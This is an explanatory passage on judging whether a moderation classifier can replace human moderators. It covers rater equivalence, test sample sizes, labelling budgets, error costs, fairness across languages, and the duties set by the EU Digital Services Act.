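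It therefore also needs a minimum level of agreement. Resnick and colleagues imagine a company that would moderate only if the best available process matched human labels at least 80% of the time. They compare this to newspapers that closed their comment sections. Most large platforms can't stop moderating, but they can rewrite a rule before automating it.

### Whether a second moderator is a fair standard

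If moderators share a mistake, a perfect classifier can fail the comparison. Suppose a policy has a right answer for every post, but all moderators wrongly remove the 10% of posts that use a certain dialect expression. On the other 90%, each moderator independently errs 10% of the time.

| Source of the decision | Share of posts decided correctly | Agreement with a second moderator |
|---|---|---|
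| First moderator | 81% | 84% |
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 81% |
| Classifier that repeats only the shared mistake | 90% | 91% |

The perfect classifier loses to the moderator because it contradicts every moderator on the dialect posts, while the classifier that learned the moderators' mistake wins easily. The perfect classifier would rank first if the standard were rulings from policy specialists who know the dialect, so a platform that believes its policy has right answers should use such rulings for at least part of the test. For a platform that treats disagreement as legitimate, a second moderator is a reasonable standard, provided the moderators represent the people whose judgement the platform wants to follow.

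### Thresholds for first review, audit and appeal

The table suggests what a platform could defend at different levels of rater equivalence, measured in its own trained moderators.

| Classifier's worth | First review | Audit of past decisions | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one moderator | Flags posts and orders the queue | Suggests extra posts for people to check | Sorts complaints by urgency |
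| About one moderator | Decides alone if the test rules out an unacceptable loss of accuracy | Suggests extra posts for people to check | Sorts complaints by urgency |
| Three or more moderators | Also decides posts that now go to two or three people | Supplies one label among several, if it is not the system under audit | Gives a second opinion to the person who decides, if it did not make the original decision |

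A classifier that performs worse than one moderator overall may still be good enough for some posts. Vargas Penagos describes "conditional delegation", a proposal in which people identify in advance the cases where a model is trustworthy and leave the rest to human review. The platform has to compare the classifier with moderators on those cases, because they are probably easy for people too. If nobody would otherwise review a post, the platform should instead ask whether the classifier's removals are accurate enough to be worth making.

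When the value is close to one, the platform should compare the two scores directly. It might accept a slightly less accurate classifier that is faster or spares people from disturbing material. But before it sees the results, it should decide how much accuracy it is willing to lose.

According to Resnick and colleagues, a classifier with a rater equivalence of three provides roughly as much information as a three-person panel. It could therefore match the accuracy of Meta's relabelling procedure, which amounts to a majority of three, but it could not audit its own decisions, because it would repeat its own mistakes.

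Appeals are harder to automate because they contain a disproportionate share of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 removals and 900 are right. If users appeal half of the wrong removals and 5% of the right ones, 50 of the 95 appeals concern mistakes. Although 90% of all the removals were right, more than half of the appealed ones were wrong, and running the same classifier again would repeat all 50 errors.

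### Lay raters, moderators and experts

These thresholds don't apply to lay raters. Suppose a classifier predicts a journalist's rating of news articles as well as five lay raters do. If the lay raters do no research, it takes 7.69 of them to match one journalist, so the classifier does worse than a journalist. If they search for evidence, it takes 3.40, so the classifier does better. By the formula for averaged ratings, five lay raters would have a correlation of about 0.63 with a journalist in the first case and 0.69 in the second, compared with about 0.65 for another journalist.

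The conversion works only if the evaluator scores the classifier, the lay raters and the journalists against the same journalists. The crowd workers in Narayanan's reanalysis hardly agreed with experts. A classifier that imitated them could predict another lay rater's judgements as well as five lay raters would and still be almost useless as a substitute for an expert.

The exchange rate shows only whether the classifier performs better or worse than one journalist. Dividing five by 7.69 doesn't give the number of journalists the classifier is equivalent to, because the power curves are not straight lines. The rate is most useful for interpreting published results, since a platform that can get two independent expert labels per post can compare the classifier with an expert directly. The rates also come from news articles, and nobody has shown that they hold for hate speech or scams.

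### How many posts to test

Suppose a moderator and a classifier judge the same 2,000 posts, and an experienced reviewer labels them independently. The classifier matches the reviewer on 79% of posts and the moderator on 75%. The gap comes entirely from posts where only one of them matches the reviewer. If there are 500 such posts, the classifier matches on 290 and the moderator on 210.

The 95% margin of error for the gap is:

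margin = 1.96 × √((d − g²) / n)

Here d is the share of posts on which exactly one of them is right (0.25), g is the gap (0.04) and n is the number of posts.

| Posts | Gap and margin, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 ± 4.9 | −0.9 to 8.9 |
| 1,200 | 4 ± 2.8 | 1.2 to 6.8 |
| 2,000 | 4 ± 2.2 | 1.8 to 6.2 |

The platform can conclude that the classifier is better with 2,000 posts but not with 400, although 400 are enough to rule out that the classifier is more than about one point worse. If the true advantage is four points, the platform needs about 1,200 posts for an 80% chance of detecting it.

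A platform needs more posts to justify replacing a moderator with a classifier that is only as good. If the true gap is zero and the platform will accept a loss of up to two points, it would need about 4,900 posts to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger loss.

If the reference label comes from another ordinary moderator, the platform can get more precision from the same labels. Either moderator can serve as the benchmark while the other provides the reference label, so the platform can score the classifier both ways and average the results. For yes-or-no decisions with the same 79% and 75% agreement, averaging reduces the margin on 2,000 posts from about 2.0 points to 1.7.

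The test posts should be a random sample of those the classifier would handle, and the classifier should not have seen them in training. The labels should come from many moderators, because almost any classifier could look good compared with three unusually careless ones.

### More posts or more labels per post

A platform with a fixed budget could buy several labels for each post and take a majority vote, or buy one label each for more posts. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that one label per post is usually better for finding out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate.

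For example, if each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. The cleaner labels increase the better classifier's expected lead by a factor of 1.32, but the same budget covers only a third as many posts, which increases the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. Because the error grows more than the lead, it becomes harder to tell which classifier is better.

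The proof covers large budgets. For smaller ones, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of classifier accuracy, label accuracy and the gap between the classifiers, and found that one label per post was consistently best. The result assumes that a reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong on every post.

Relying on one label per post can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse classifier, if majority voting mainly improves labels on posts where the better classifier has the advantage, or if unlabelled posts are expensive. Platforms have plenty of posts, but biased label errors are a real danger. If a classifier learned from the same reviewers who provide the reference labels, their errors will tend to favour it. A majority vote would reduce the problem only on posts that most reviewers got right.

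To compare a classifier with a single moderator, the platform treats the moderator as the second classifier. It therefore needs two human judgements per post: the moderator's decision and one reference label.

Google Research reached a compatible conclusion by simulating budgets with 100 to 50,000 items and 1 to 500 raters per item. Adding items was generally better for measuring how often a model matches the majority, while adding raters was better for measuring whether it captures the range of opinion, which often took more than ten raters per item. In the simulations, about 1,000 labels could be enough for a reliable comparison if they were split well between items and raters. That would be too few for the four-point gap above, because two labels on each of 500 posts would leave a margin of 4.4 points.

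Some questions still require more labels per post. To show that a classifier is worth at least three moderators, a platform needs at least four labels per post, one of them for scoring. It also needs extra labels to identify which posts the classifier gets wrong. If two moderators agree on a post, almost everyone might agree with them, or they might both belong to a 60% majority. If the classifier contradicts them, its mistake is much more obvious in the first case.

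A sensible design would therefore collect two labels for each of 2,000 posts and eight more for a random 200 of them, or 5,600 labels in total. The 200 posts with ten labels each would show whether the classifier's errors fall on borderline posts, as a moderator's probably would, or on clear ones.

### When one kind of mistake costs more

Suppose a moderator has 75% agreement on 1,000 posts and a classifier has 79%. The moderator misses 100 violations and removes 150 acceptable posts, while the classifier misses 140 violations and removes 70 acceptable posts. The table gives each wrongful removal a weight of 1.

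| Cost of a missed violation | Moderator's total cost | Classifier's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 210 |
| 2 | 350 | 350 |
| 3 | 450 | 490 |

The classifier is better for a policy on mild insults, where a missed violation may be no worse than a wrongful removal. The platform should keep the moderator for threats of violence, where a missed violation could easily be three times as bad as a wrongful removal, even though the classifier agrees with the reviewer more often than the moderator does.

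Many classifiers that look unsuitable for a serious policy may just have the wrong cutoff, which a platform can correct if the classifier outputs a reliable probability. If a missed violation is three times as harmful as a wrongful removal, the platform minimises expected harm by removing any post with more than a 25% chance of being a violation. It should choose this cutoff on one set of posts and test the classifier on another.

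Makhijani and colleagues explain that the harm from a violating post on Facebook depends on its severity and how many people see it. The company's simulations valued a review by the bad experiences it would prevent relative to the effort it took. A test that counts every post equally could therefore favour a classifier that handles thousands of obscure posts well but misses a few that reach millions. Sampling posts in proportion to their expected views would correct for this.

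A classifier can catch fewer violations than a moderator and still prevent more harmful views, because it acts sooner. A moderator who catches 75% of violations, but only after each has received half of its views, prevents 37.5% of the harmful views. A classifier that catches 65% of violations as soon as they are posted prevents 65%. But its wrongful removals also take effect immediately, and an acceptable post about a current event may have lost its value by the time the author wins an appeal.

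### Results by policy, language and group

A classifier that does well on average can still be much worse than a moderator on a particular policy or in a particular language. York and McSherry (2026), in the EFF article *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, cite leaked Meta documents according to which the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of its deletions of Arabic posts were mistakes. The software is several years old, so the figure is weak evidence about current models, but it shows how large a gap between languages can become.

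Testing may be least reliable for the languages where it matters most. York and McSherry also describe a 2025 report that found errors and bias in labelled datasets for languages such as Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke them. If the reference labels are poor, even a separate score for each language will be misleading. Until the platform finds competent reviewers, it has no sound basis for replacing its current moderators.

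Testing each combination of policy and language separately requires many more labels. A platform with ten policies and the EU's 24 official languages has 240 combinations. Testing each on 1,200 posts would take 288,000 posts and twice as many human judgements. Even if the classifier and the moderators were equally good everywhere, the classifier would look significantly better in about six combinations by chance, so the platform should confirm surprising results on new posts.

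The largest companies may be able to afford that many labels, but most others may not. A smaller platform could test its most common combinations and keep moderators for the rest. It shouldn't assume that a classifier that passed in English would also pass in Maltese.

Groups of users can also differ within a language. Resnick and colleagues point out that a classifier could outscore a three-person panel overall and still do worse on items from one group, such as essays by women. They suggest drawing a separate power curve for each measure of fairness. They also recommend calculating rater equivalence with labels from different groups of raters, since a classifier might predict liberals' judgements well and conservatives' badly. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* calls for platforms to keep evaluating automated moderation for the users most at risk.

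### When users adapt to the classifier

A test on past posts measures how the classifier would have handled content that people wrote under a different moderation system. Resnick and colleagues use the term "fixed environment fallacy" for the assumption that this content will stay the same. If a journal used a language model equivalent to five reviewers, they write, authors might learn what scores well and tailor their papers to it. Spammers and harassers have at least as much reason to learn what a moderation classifier misses.

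Once users find a blind spot in a classifier, they can exploit it every time until the platform fixes it. A classifier that did modestly better than a single moderator in the test could therefore fall behind within weeks, especially on policies that organised groups try to evade.

The raters' standards can change too. Resnick and colleagues cite research on "prevalence-induced concept change", in which people apply a category more broadly when clear examples become rare. If a classifier removes most of the obvious abuse, raters may label milder posts as abusive. The classifier's measured accuracy would then fall even though its decisions had not changed. Mixing old posts into each audit would help the platform tell whether the raters' standards had shifted.

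The platform therefore has to repeat the comparison after deployment, testing moderators as well as the classifier. If both scores fall, the posts have probably become harder, but if only the classifier's score falls, users may have found a weakness in it. On a platform that makes 10,000 decisions a day, two human judgements on each of 1,000 posts a month would amount to less than 1% of all decisions. The monthly margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the platform would detect a large decline quickly but a small one only after several months.

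These audits also keep some experienced moderators at work, who may notice a new kind of abuse before it shows up in the scores.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

Resnick and colleagues accept that a classifier with a higher rater equivalence may still be the wrong choice, because human institutions do more than make accurate predictions. A review process also determines who is responsible for a decision and trains the people who will make later ones.

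EFF goes further, recommending that automation should "help, not replace, human moderators". York and McSherry base this on the errors described above and on automated systems' difficulty with context. Those are good reasons to keep moderators where the classifier does worse, but weaker ones where a fair test shows it does better. EFF's call for people to decide appeals is easier to defend, because many of a classifier's mistakes are appealed.

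A person who only approves the classifier's decisions adds little accountability. Vargas Penagos reports an argument by Griffin and Stallman that platforms don't need human moderators just to have someone to hold responsible, because the law already makes the company liable. On that view, people are useful if they improve the system or can explain its decisions to users. A small team with the authority to overrule the classifier and change it could meet this standard when thousands of reviewers who just click "approve" would not.

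### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which EUR-Lex (2026) lists as in force, allows platforms to automate moderation. In the text published by the Council of the EU, the rules on reporting set no minimum accuracy, but several duties in the Act affect the decision to replace a moderator.

| Stage | What the platform must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Tell the affected user about any use of automation in the decision | 17 |
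| Complaint | Offer free complaints for at least six months, with decisions under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means" | 20 |
| Outside dispute | Engage in good faith with a certified body, whose decision is not binding, and pay its fees if the user wins | 21 |
| Yearly report | Publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, and the number of decisions reversed after complaints | 15 |
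| Very large platforms | Report every six months, break down accuracy by official EU language, and pay for a yearly independent audit | 37, 42 |

Micro and small companies are exempt from most of these duties unless they run a very large platform.

The rule on complaints is looser than EFF's recommendation. Staff must supervise the decisions, but a classifier can sort complaints or propose an answer. Vargas Penagos concludes that the act provides for human involvement at the complaint stage but doesn't require a person to review every moderation decision.

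EU data protection law complicates replacing a moderator with software because, in principle, it prohibits basing decisions that significantly affect a person solely on automated processing. Vargas Penagos argues that the prohibition covers moderation, but that its exception for decisions authorised by law applies because the Digital Services Act permits automation and provides safeguards. This interpretation draws partly on a court ruling about credit scores, so a court could still rule differently on moderation. In the credit score case, the court treated an automated score as a decision when it played a determining role in the outcome, so having a person approve whatever the software proposes might not change the legal position.

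Some content has stricter rules. Platforms must provide human review when users dispute a copyright removal. When they use automated tools against terrorist content, they must have appropriate safeguards, particularly human oversight. Before suspending a news outlet's account or restricting its posts under their own rules, very large platforms must explain why and normally give the outlet 24 hours to respond. A classifier that acts immediately could not handle those cases alone, even if it performed as well as a large panel of moderators.

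The reporting rules could eventually make classifiers easier to compare. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* explains that since July 2025 platforms have had to use common templates, which cover the accuracy of automated moderation. But Article 15 doesn't define an error, so a platform could score its classifier against crowd workers, its own moderators or policy specialists and get a different error rate from each.

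The act also requires very large platforms to report the number, training and language skills of their human moderators, but not their error rate. An automated error rate of 8% could therefore be better or much worse than that of the moderators the classifier replaced. To show which, a platform would also have to publish its moderators' error rate, measured on the same posts and against the same reviewers' decisions.
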